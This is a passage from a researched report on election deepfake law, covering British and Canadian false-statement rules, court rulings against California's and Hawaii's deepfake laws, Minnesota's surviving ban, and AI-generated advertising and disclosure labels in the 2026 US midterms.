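| **What the publisher must have known or intended** | Meant to affect the election, but reasonable belief is a defence if the publisher can show it | Knew it was false and meant to affect the election | Meant to mislead |
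| **Someone who shares it in good faith** | Guilty if they meant to affect the election and can't show that their belief was reasonable | Not guilty | Not guilty |

In Britain, the candidate can easily show that the fake confession concerns her personal conduct, because the High Court has said that an accusation of corruption is personal. A judge would probably also accept that a realistic confession states a fact, since the election court in the Woolas case was willing to treat what a leaflet implied as a statement of fact. Proving falsity is harder. She has to show that she took no bribe, or persuade the court that a fake confession is a false statement in its own right. No British court appears to have decided whether it is.

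Her best chance before the vote is a temporary court order against repeating the claim. The low standard of proof helps her, but she still has to find someone to name in the order. She could pursue people who shared the recording, some of whom may have broken the law through carelessness, but there could be thousands of them within two days.

As under Ohio's procedure, a dishonest candidate could exploit the low standard to attack an authentic recording. The person who posted it might be the only one able to prove that it was real, and might not want to give up their anonymity by coming to court. A cautious judge would want more evidence than the candidate's denial, but would have little time to get it.

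If she lost, she could petition to void the result. She would normally have to connect the recording to the winner or the winner's campaign. Another part of the 1983 Act voids an election if illegal practices were so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result. It's unclear whether one recording would qualify, however many people shared it.

In Canada, her case is simpler under section 480.1. She has to show only that she never said the words, and whether she took the bribe doesn't matter. Showing this may still require expert evidence if the conversation supposedly took place in private.

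The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the law, can ask a court for an injunction during the campaign, but the application must name whoever would have to obey it. A platform that hosts the recording without meaning to mislead anyone is probably not committing the offence. The commissioner can also ask a judge to order a platform to hand over records that might identify the account's owner. Two days is very little time for that, especially if the owner is abroad. There is no time limit on prosecuting the offence, so investigators could keep looking for years. But the election result would stand unless a court found that the fraud had changed it.

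## California: deepfake bans and platform duties in court

In September 2024 California passed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted the people who distribute them, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label them. John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against both in August 2025, for different reasons. Fabricated recordings should be easier to judge than the claims at issue in Ohio, so these rulings give a better idea of what American courts will accept.

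### Two laws with nearly the same definition

Both laws covered "materially deceptive" content, meaning audio or visual media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. They applied to fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and to some that were likely to undermine confidence in the result, such as a fake video of an election official.

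| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who had to comply** | Anyone who distributed or republished the content | Platforms with at least a million users in California |
| **When it applied** | From 120 days before an election, and until 60 days after it for content about election officials or voting equipment | Removal from 120 days before an election and labels from six months before, with 60 days afterwards for some content |
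| **Satire and parody** | Allowed with a label | Exempt |
| **Who could sue** | The government and anyone who received the content | Government lawyers, and candidates or officials who had reported the content |
| **Remedies** | Court orders, damages and legal costs | Court orders |

Suppose a Californian reported a fake video of a candidate for governor four weeks before the vote. Under AB 2655, the platform had 36 hours to tell that person what it had done. If it knew the video met the law's definition, or recklessly ignored that possibility, it had to remove the video within 72 hours of the report. It also had to find and remove identical or substantially similar copies. An election commission that rules on one advertisement at a time can't do this. Outside the removal period, the platform had to add a label saying the video "has been manipulated and is not authentic".

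A candidate who disagreed with the platform's decision could go to court, and the case would take priority over others. But AB 2655 gave no remedy to a user whose post the platform had wrongly removed, as *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) points out. A cautious platform would therefore remove any post it had doubts about.

### How a parody of Kamala Harris became the test case

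Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On 26 July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI-generated copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and "a deep state puppet". He put the word "parody" in the title. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Elon Musk reposted the video and it gained more than 100 million views. Two days later Gavin Newsom, California's governor, wrote that it should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

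He signed both bills on 17 September. Kohls's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, say on their *Kohls v. Bonta* case page that they filed suit minutes later. AB 2839 took effect immediately, and Mendez temporarily blocked it on 2 October. California had only about two weeks to enforce it and never developed a caseload like Ohio's, so the rulings rest almost entirely on the wording of the laws.

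Others joined the challenge, including X, the video platform Rumble, the satirical news site The Babylon Bee, and the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group that represents several of them, reports that Rickert wanted to repost the Harris video and AI-generated images of Donald Trump being arrested, but held back because of AB 2655. This is weak evidence of a chilling effect, because AB 2655 imposed no duty on Rickert, who risked only having a platform remove or label her posts.

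### Why Section 230 blocked the platform law

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble were online services or that their users had made the posts, so the argument was about whether AB 2655 treated the platforms as publishers.

Judge Mendez ruled on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 preempted California's platform law. He reasoned that publishers decide what to print and what to withdraw, so suing a platform for failing to remove a post treats it as a publisher. He compared adding a label to editing, because a label changes how the post appears. The duty to provide a reporting system failed because it depended on the removal and labeling duties.

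He also relied on a clause that protects services from liability for giving users tools to restrict objectionable material. This part of his ruling is less convincing, because the clause seems meant for services that offer such tools, whereas California wanted to act against services that didn't.

In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California barred the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. California then agreed, in a *Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) with Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee, not to enforce it against any service that Section 230 covers. Because the law applied only to online platforms, the state could then enforce it against almost no one. Judge Mendez didn't decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

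An early draft of the bill included a clause preserving everyone's rights under Section 230, but legislators deleted it, and a state senate committee later warned that a legal challenge was likely.

The platforms argued that the law was both unlawful and unworkable. X's users publish roughly 170 billion posts a year and sent the company about 224 million reports in the first half of 2024. Rumble relies on human reviewers, and its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day. Mendez agreed that compliance would be nearly impossible, partly because at least 866 people would count as candidates in 2026.

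That figure is misleading. In X Corp.'s own breakdown, 539 of these people are county and city clerks, whom AB 2655 classed as election officials. The rest comes from assuming two candidates for each office. A platform could easily keep a list of a few hundred candidates. Finding out within 72 hours whether one of them really said something is much harder, and so is deciding what counts as a fake. X gave the example of a five-second clip in which JD Vance said that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits". The words were authentic, but the clip changed their meaning by ending just before he added that this didn't apply to him or Trump.

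### California's appeal

California appealed on 19 September 2025, in Ninth Circuit case 25-6138. It argued that AB 2655 did not treat platforms as publishers, because publishers choose what to carry and the law left platforms no choice. X Corp. replied that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's choice about other people's posts. It added that platforms would still have to judge which posts met the law's definition, and noted that California's own lawyers would not say whether the Harris video did. X has the better argument, because Section 230 would give platforms little protection if a state could avoid it by making removal compulsory.

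California's stronger argument was that platforms only had to respond to reports, not search for deepfakes. But the duty to find copies required some searching. X also cited Ninth Circuit decisions that protect platforms from liability for failing to remove content, whether or not they had a duty to look for it.

Finally, the state argued that a platform would be punished for breaking a statute, not for a publishing decision. As X answered, that is true of every statute, and the Ninth Circuit has already applied Section 230 to claims under unfair competition and child pornography laws.

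The platforms and content creators filed their answers on 11 March 2026, and FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting them a week later. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no later step, and no Ninth Circuit decision appears to be public as of early December 2026. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, and California will probably lose it, given the court's earlier decisions.

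### Why the ban on distributing deepfakes failed

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025, basing his decision on the First Amendment. He found that the law discriminated between speakers and messages in three ways, any of which could trigger strict scrutiny.

The law restricted speech by content, because it applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and ballots. It discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one. A campaign could have made a labeled fake video of its own candidate rescuing a child, but an opponent could not have made one of the same candidate ignoring the child. The law also discriminated by speaker, because broadcasters and candidates depicting themselves could use deceptive content with a disclaimer, while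 most other people could not.

California replied that it was punishing a kind of fraud or defamation. Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, reports that the state described the deepfakes as lies that cause "specific tangible harms". Mendez answered that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and be harmed as a result, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. Defamation law also limits who can sue, but AB 2839 let any recipient sue. Ohio's law had the same weakness because it let any person complain.

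He did accept that California had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes. The state had cited robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Its expert also gave evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep them from voting. This evidence helped California, whereas Minnesota's appeal to common sense had failed in 2014.

The law failed because Mendez thought California had less restrictive ways to protect elections. People can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could also pay for public education about AI, or encourage fact-checking. California's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The challengers' expert said some solutions already work on a large scale, such as X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, and the AI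 chatbot Grok.

These alternatives are weaker than the opinion suggests. A libel case can outlast the election by years, as Driehaus's did. Community Notes can attach corrections to many posts, but that doesn't prove the corrections appear before people vote. Still, the state had to prove the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would. A state defending a similar law should measure how long corrections take to appear and how many voters see them.

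He also found AB 2839 too vague. Whether a fake video is "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. A video that shows a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else. Early in the case, California said that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real. At a later hearing, its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the video, so Kohls could hardly have known whether it did.

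The injunction protects only Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee. In theory, California could still enforce AB 2839 against someone else, but that person could cite a ruling that the whole law is unconstitutional.

### Satire that people believe

California argued that real satire fell outside AB 2839 because it doesn't claim to be an authentic record. Mendez disagreed because AI-generated voices had made the satirists' videos sound real, some viewers had believed them, and the law did not require that anyone be fooled.

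The law allowed satire if it carried a label saying that it had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". Mendez treated this as compelled speech. He found that the required lettering would fill the screen in many videos, and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size rule, but Mendez rejected the offer because the remaining rule would have required labels on jokes but not on serious attempts to deceive.

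The label's size was the easiest of these problems to fix. A small label inside the video would spoil fewer jokes than a large one. It would also be more reliable than labeling the video in its title, as Kohls did, because a title can disappear when somebody copies the file.

Hawaii's law, Act 191, banned the reckless distribution of realistic fakes that might harm a candidate or change how people vote, unless they carried a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any other text. It applied from February of every election year until the November vote, and a first offence could be a petty misdemeanour. It had no exception for satire. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien challenged it together. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which would read "Satire and parody require labels".

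Hawaii's lawyers argued that the two plaintiffs had no reason to worry, because no reasonable viewer believes satire. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected this argument in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for news and that fact-checkers had investigated them. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, one site consulted 15 sources before reporting that the headline "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" had no basis.

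This evidence helped the satirists get into court, but it is also the best argument for a label. If people believe plainly absurd jokes, they will believe subtler ones too. But a legislature that exempts satire encourages people who make deceptive fakes to claim the exemption. AB 2655 exempted satire without defining it, which would have left each platform to decide what counted as satire.

O'Brien's account of what she withheld is better than most evidence of a chilling effect, because she described particular images and when she wanted to post them. But like COAST's account, it comes from a plaintiff.

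Park applied strict scrutiny and permanently blocked Act 191 on 30 January 2026, three days before its restrictions were due to resume. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes the law as a disclaimer requirement. Park blocked it even though the state could say that it banned nothing that carried the right notice.

### Minnesota's law survives for now

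Minnesota's ban is still in force, mainly because of who challenged it and when. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law while their case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the judges held that Franson had undermined her claim of urgency by waiting until 16 months after the law passed to sue.

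X sued separately in *X Corp. v. Ellison*. In 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino put its constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, but let its Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December she ruled that X had no standing to bring the Section 230 claim. Minnesota's law punishes only those who spread a deepfake intending to injure a candidate or influence an election. X had offered no evidence that it did so, and its lawyer acknowledged this, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

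None of these decisions found the law constitutional. No later ruling on X's remaining claims appears to be public, although the appeal that had delayed them is over. When a court reaches the First Amendment question, it will have to follow two Eighth Circuit decisions against Minnesota's other bans on false political statements, including the August 2026 ruling on false claims about voting, so the deepfake ban will be hard to defend.

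### What a narrower law would need

Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called Hawaii's law overly broad. Mendez suggested several ways to narrow California's. A state could punish only false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them. It could limit the law to false claims about provable facts, such as when, where and how to vote, although the Eighth Circuit's later ruling has made that option legally less secure. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only if a false statement had harmed them.

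A law that met his other objections would treat flattering fakes like damaging ones and give no special privileges to candidates or broadcasters. It would drop any test that depends on predicting what voters will do. For satire, the test could be whether a reasonable person who watched the whole video would believe the event took place. Harris's cloned voice sounded real, but few people would believe she had called herself a deep state puppet in her own advertisement.

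These repairs involve trade-offs. Covering flattering fakes would remove the viewpoint problem, but it would restrict more speech and make the law harder to justify as the least restrictive option. Requiring proof of actual harm would protect speakers, but a candidate could often prove it only after losing the election. Any law limited to elections would also still single out a topic. A general ban on realistic impersonation, covering private citizens as well as politicians, would weaken that objection and resemble older laws against misusing a person's likeness.

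A law requiring a small label on all deceptive deepfakes, serious or satirical, has a better chance in court than a ban. Judge Mendez criticised the surviving parts of AB 2839 for not requiring labels broadly. But he also held that compelled disclosures of this kind face strict scrutiny, so even a modest label requirement might be struck down.

### Can a state give platforms any duty?

Under Mendez's reading of Section 230, a state can't require platforms to remove or label their users' deepfakes. Requiring removal only after an official finding, as the Victorian committee in Australia proposed, probably wouldn't help, because the platform would still be liable for failing to remove someone else's post. Minnesota's approach avoids the conflict by covering only those who intend to influence an election, but it therefore hardly affects a platform that takes no interest in why people post.

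A duty only to offer a reporting form and answer complaints might fare better in court. Mendez struck down California's version largely because it depended on removal and labelling. He would probably object to a free-standing version too, under the clause on filtering tools, but that was the weaker part of his reasoning. States could also require platforms to keep public records of political advertisements. This would not force platforms to remove anything, though the Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to some compelled transparency reports.

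Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone partly responsible for creating the content as a provider. If a platform's own AI tool generates the fake, a state has a good argument that the immunity doesn't apply, although none of these cases tested it. Section 230 also doesn't affect federal criminal law, so Congress could, without amending it, make it a crime for a platform to knowingly spread certain election deepfakes, but the law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

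## AI disclosure laws in the 2026 United States midterm campaign

The rulings in California and Hawaii left most other states' deepfake laws in force for the November 2026 midterm elections. Sponsors ran more than 200 AI-generated advertisements, and most of those that researchers identified had no AI label, though the law probably didn't require one for many of them.

### Which advertisements needed a label

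In June 2026, 28 of the 31 states with election deepfake laws required disclosure. According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), by the AI policy scholar Stefani Langehennig, the other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, banned certain deepfakes even if they were labeled. In October, Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) put 27 states in the first group and four in the second. The total was still 31, so the two sources probably classified the laws differently.

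Louisiana's law of June 2026 requires a clear AI warning on certain campaign advertisements that falsely depict a candidate. A sponsor who omits the warning and damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters risks a $2,000 fine and two years in prison. But the law excludes candidates for federal office, so it doesn't require a warning on a fake video of someone running for Congress.

Maryland's ban looks stricter because a label is no defence, but prosecutors have more to prove. They must show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing someone's vote, and that there was actual or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition. The law doesn't define harm, and Langehennig points out that misleading voters about a candidate isn't automatically enough. A sponsor could therefore break Louisiana's labelling rule by accident more easily than it could break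 Maryland's ban deliberately.

No federal law required campaigns to label AI-generated content. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The FCC also proposed in 2024 that broadcasters disclose AI content in political advertisements, but no such requirement applied in 2026. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees federal campaign finance, declined in September 2024 to write a rule on AI. It said that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign applied regardless of the technology used. That ban does little to help a candidate whose opponent openly sponsors a deepfake.

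In October 2026 Shontel Brown, a Democratic congresswoman, proposed a national requirement that simulated or altered video and audio of candidates carry either an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol resembling the copyright sign. The proposal came too late for the midterms.

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* lists Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among the large platforms with their own disclosure rules for political advertisements. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content and keeps the advertisements in a public library. Instagram also automatically labels images made or changed with certain AI editing tools, which is one of the few measures that can apply to unpaid posts.

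These rules apply in every state, so they partly fill the federal gap. But they depend heavily on advertisers' honesty, and outsiders can't easily check the results. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that researchers have had to look for AI in the Meta and Google advertising libraries by hand because they could not automate a search for altered material.

### How many advertisements, and who paid for them

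The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, keeps the best running count. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) provides the May figures below, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) provides the September figures. Solender gives the project's totals for October. The October percentages come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

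| | Late May | Early September | 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI advertisements found** | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| **Spending on them** | $19.7 million | Just under $80 million | $137 million |
| **Share without an AI disclaimer** | 52% | 69% | More than 70% |
| **Share from the Republican side** | 70% | 80% | More than 80% |

After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the final spending total at $187 million and reported that 90 per cent of the advertisements were Republican. The total was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, which implies about $60,000 for that cycle. Campaigns did use AI less in 2024, but so small a figure suggests that few people were tracking the spending as well.

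These totals are all too low. The project finds AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff watch for suspicious visuals. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said these methods catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of a candidate in Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but miss subtler uses. An AI-generated street scene behind a real candidate would be easy to overlook.

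Some of the growth also reflects more searching, since the project's staff had only just begun checking advertisements for AI in May. But 20 of the 33 AI advertisements they had found by then had first appeared since the start of April, so campaigns were clearly also using AI more.

Even $187 million is a small part of American campaign spending. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for all political advertising by late October, which makes the AI share less than 2 per cent. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that advertisers spent $100 million on Ohio's Senate race alone in the two weeks to 11 October.

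However, spending is a poor measure of how much AI content voters saw. The totals estimate what sponsors paid to run the advertisements, not what it cost to make them, and reliable production figures are hard to find. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen told PolitiFact that the kind of falsehoods AI can produce once needed "a full movie studio" (Tuquero, 2026). Now a candidate can make a video with a cheap or free tool and post it without paying for distribution, so it adds nothing to the total.

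Campaigns' expense reports are little help in identifying AI-generated content. Gueorguieva and colleagues matched their sample of candidates with federal reports and reports from four states, and found 129 who had reported spending on AI tools. Only four had paid for tools that generate images or other graphics. Most of the tools were for contacting voters or for logistics. Washington State goes further than most by requiring campaigns to report the vendor, cost and target audience when they pay for synthetic media in an advertisement, but campaigns that use free tools have no payment to report.

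### What the missing labels mean

Langehennig warns that the 69 per cent figure includes uses of AI that impersonate nobody, and that it doesn't establish how many advertisements broke a law. In Georgia, for example, Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran an advertisement with deepfakes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, to mock his campaign's reported spending on hair and make-up. Ossoff said the advertisement should come down immediately. It had no AI label, and Georgia law didn't require one.

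Most of the laws also apply only near an election, so a sponsor could legally run an unlabelled deepfake all spring.

On the other hand, the method makes labelled advertisements easier to find, because a search for disclaimers turns up every sponsor who used one. An unlabelled advertisement is counted only if a journalist or researcher notices it. The true share of AI advertisements without a label is therefore probably higher than 69 per cent. The same problem makes it risky to conclude that sponsors became less honest between May and September, particularly since the May figure is based on 33 advertisements.

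### AI content from 12,977 candidates

Advertisements that attract news coverage are a skewed sample of how campaigns use AI. For a broader sample, Gueorguieva and colleagues identified 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, and collected the candidates' websites, X posts and emails where they could find them. They then ran detection software on almost 30,000 pieces of text and more than 104,000 images. The results are estimates because the software misses some AI-generated content and wrongly flags some human-made content.

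The study classed 7.6 per cent of the text and 6.1 per cent of the images as AI-generated. Challengers used more AI than incumbents, whose scores were about 20 per cent lower. Republicans scored only about 5 per cent higher than Democrats, in sharp contrast to the Wesleyan counts. The two sources cover different periods, and the study left out video, but the most likely explanation is that both parties use AI for ordinary text and pictures, while Republican groups were much keener to pay for conspicuous attack advertisements.

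Hardly any campaigns disclosed AI-generated content. The researchers found one campaign website with a notice that it contained such content, but the notice didn't specify which content. In a random sample of 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged, none had a disclosure from the candidate or from X.

The 505 images show that few campaigns label AI content voluntarily, and that voters on X couldn't rely on the platform to label it for them. The study did not measure whether candidates obeyed the law, because that would have required judging whether each image was deceptive, which the researchers chose not to do. In most states, for example, a generated picture of a sunrise behind a slogan needs no label.

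The study also tested whether candidates used less AI once their state had a law. In a simple comparison, candidates in states with disclosure laws scored about 6 per cent higher for AI use than those in states with no law, and candidates in states with prohibition laws scored about 15 per cent higher. That could easily be because legislators act where AI is already common. A second model therefore compared a state's candidates after its law took effect with its candidates beforehand and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. It also adjusted for party, incumbency, funding and how partisan the district was.

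| Candidates | Estimated difference under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| **Federal** | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| **State** | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| **Municipal** | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

A negative number means less AI content. For all candidates together, the interval includes zero, so the study found no overall association. Federal candidates used slightly less AI under a disclosure law, but Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

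The paper's summary that the association is confined to federal candidates is slightly too strong. The estimate for state candidates is nearly as large but less certain, so the data don't show that the laws worked differently at the two levels. One borderline result out of four is also weak evidence that the laws had any effect.

More importantly, the outcome covered all detectable AI content, while the laws mostly concern deceptive depictions. A campaign could stop making deepfakes because of a disclosure law but keep drafting its emails with a chatbot, and its figures would look almost unchanged. The result is good evidence that the laws haven't discouraged ordinary uses of AI, which should reassure people who worry about a chilling effect, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the laws discourage deepfakes.

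### Oregon and the demon governor

Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Congress in Oregon, gave the state's 2024 disclosure law one of its first tests when he posted a series of unlabelled AI videos on his campaign's Facebook account. In one, the Democratic congresswoman Janelle Bynum hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, Bynum, who has claws, and Governor Tina Kotek, whose eyes glow red, menace terrified children in an apparent Satanic ritual. That second video had more than 300,000 views by early July.

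VanderHart (2026) reports in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* that Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different district, asked for an investigation on 15 May. Lockwood lost his primary that month, and in July the Oregon Secretary of State's office was still investigating. If the office decides that a candidate broke the law, it can go to court, where a judge can impose a fine of up to $10,000. The process could still lead to a fine, but it was too slow to get a video labelled before people voted.

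The dispute is over the wording of the law, which requires disclosure of a depiction that a reasonable person "would believe is of a real individual" but that "did not actually occur". Read literally, this covers the ritual, because Oregonians would recognise the governor and the ritual never took place. Lockwood appears to argue that viewers must also be likely to mistake the scene for real life, and he cites the law's exemption for satire and parody.

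Another clause, which Gueorguieva and colleagues quote, compares the impression a video gives with the one a reasonable person would get from the "unaltered, original version". That comparison works for a doctored speech, but a wholly invented ritual has no original to compare it with.

Lockwood has the better argument about this video, because viewers could tell from the glowing eyes that it was fake, even without a label. But the test he prefers would also exempt some of his more believable posts. One appeared to show AI-generated rioters in black swarming Trump supporters in Portland. Viewers could well mistake it for news footage, but the law may not cover it under either reading if it depicts no identifiable person.

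The state's other active investigation that July concerned a county commission candidate who may have used AI-generated images of herself. Such images could mislead voters about her, but states passed these laws in response to attacks on opponents. Lockwood called the complaint against him an attempt to "weaponize" the law. He had an interest in saying so, but Doyle did belong to the opposing party. An office that has to investigate images of demons and candidates' flattering pictures of themselves will also have less time for a convincing fake.

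### Michigan's label becomes part of the joke

Michigan's disclosure law was about two years old when AI videos filled the state's primary campaign for governor. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*, describes one from June by the Republican Aric Nesbitt, who has since left the race. It showed him driving a tractor towards a fallen Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor, with the words "Justice is coming". At the end, an AI-generated copy of Dana Nessel, the Democratic attorney general, said that Michigan law required her to say that AI had made the video, and added that it "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur".

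Nesbitt delivered the disclosure through a second deepfake, which mocked both the law and one of the state's leading Democrats. It was a better label than most because viewers could both see and hear it, and it stated plainly that the events were invented. But it did not tone down a video whose content alarmed some viewers.

In a more troubling example from Michigan's Senate race, an advertisement by the political spending group Front Line Action put the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed into a fabricated family photograph with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. Another scene had El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group said the advertisement was "grounded in" his public statements and in records about him and his associates.

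Solender reports that the advertisement carried a written and a spoken notice that all or part of it was made with AI. The notices didn't specify which part, so a viewer could accept that AI drew the board game and still assume that the family photograph was real. A label on the photograph stating that it was fabricated would be more useful and hardly longer.

Stacy Garrity, a Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, included the AI disclosure in the script of an advertisement attacking Governor Josh Shapiro. An AI-generated Shapiro announced that AI had made the advertisement, thanks to data centres, then "admitted" to fast-tracking data centres after their backers gave him $5 million. The disclosure makes clear that the advertisement is AI-generated, but does not show whether the accusation is true.

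By mid-July, Michigan's AI advertisements had led to only one campaign finance complaint. Campaigns may have been complying, or rivals may not have bothered to complain. The labelled examples at least suggest that organised sponsors will add a notice when the rule is clear, perhaps because doing so is little burden.

### Texas puts real remarks in an invented scene

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets of AI advertisements. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, was the state's attorney general. A Paxton advertisement showed Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is non-binary and creates six genders. By the end he was drawing on an open Bible in crayon, depicting himself with a crown.

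Dale Leal reports that the advertisement quotes Talarico's real remarks but places them in an unbelievable setting. A notice appears at the bottom of the screen 20 seconds in, saying that AI generated some of the video.

In March, Republicans had already published an AI-generated Talarico reading his own posts aloud, which added little to the posts. The Genesis advertisement goes further by depicting him defacing a Bible, which many Texan voters would find offensive and which nobody has suggested he did. The script also turns his separate statements about God and about sex into a plan to rewrite scripture.

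Texas law offered him little protection. The state bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, which in 2026 meant from early October. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove an intent to deceive voters. Paxton's campaign could point to the absurd setting and the AI notice, which isn't a complete defence in Texas but would make intent harder to prove. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill that would have required AI disclosures in political advertisements, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Talarico, then a state legislator, told NBC he had tried to ban deepfakes from campaigns altogether.

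Other groups published their deepfakes long before October. In June, a conservative non-profit called Citizens for Sanity released six AI advertisements about Talarico, which had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June. One showed him at the border, unrolling a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" for a group of armed, tattooed men. Tuquero traced this to Talarico's real remark that the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the advertisement left out the lock.

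Viewers would have learned from a label that Talarico never unrolled the mat, but few of them can have believed that he did. The lock made the advertisement misleading, and viewers needed a correction, not a label, to learn about it. A complainant under a law like South Australia's could at least have asked for one, although an official might have decided that the scene was only a caricature of a policy.

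Talarico won, but his victory is weak evidence that deepfakes don't work, because Republicans lost badly in many races that year and nobody knows how many votes he would have won without the deepfakes. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

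### Do labels help viewers?

A label can only make a difference if viewers see it. Someone who scrolled past Paxton's advertisement after 15 seconds saw the Bible but not the notice. South Australia's rule avoids this problem by requiring the text to stay on screen throughout. Researchers can easily miss the problem in experiments, because participants who are paying attention to a post are more likely to read its label than people half-watching television.

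Labels seem to have some effect on people who do see them. Langehennig describes a 2025 study that tested warnings on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Those who saw a label were less likely to believe the post's claim. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated barely changed how willing people were to share or otherwise engage with it. Most American disclosure laws require roughly that kind of label.

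The result makes sense, since people share political material because it is funny or hurts the other side, whether or not it is real. It also means that a labelled deepfake can spread about as far as an unlabelled one. If somebody crops the notice out of a copy, later viewers of that copy won't see it.

Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In another experiment that Langehennig cites, participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, and she sees this as a risk for accurate information too. The notice on the Genesis advertisement, for example, described the footage accurately, but a voter who read it might conclude that Talarico had never called God non-binary, when he had.

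Disclosure may also hurt honest advertisers. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. A campaign that discloses its use of AI to illustrate a true claim about a library closure loses some trust, while a rival who makes a convincing fake without disclosing it keeps that trust unless someone finds out.

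This gives campaigns a reason to break the law, and the penalties are often too small or too slow to deter them. A group that can spend millions on a Senate race is unlikely to worry about a $10,000 fine that might arrive after the election. Outside groups may also mind the label less than candidates do, because they are not on the ballot. That could help explain why Front Line Action announced its use of AI twice in one advertisement.

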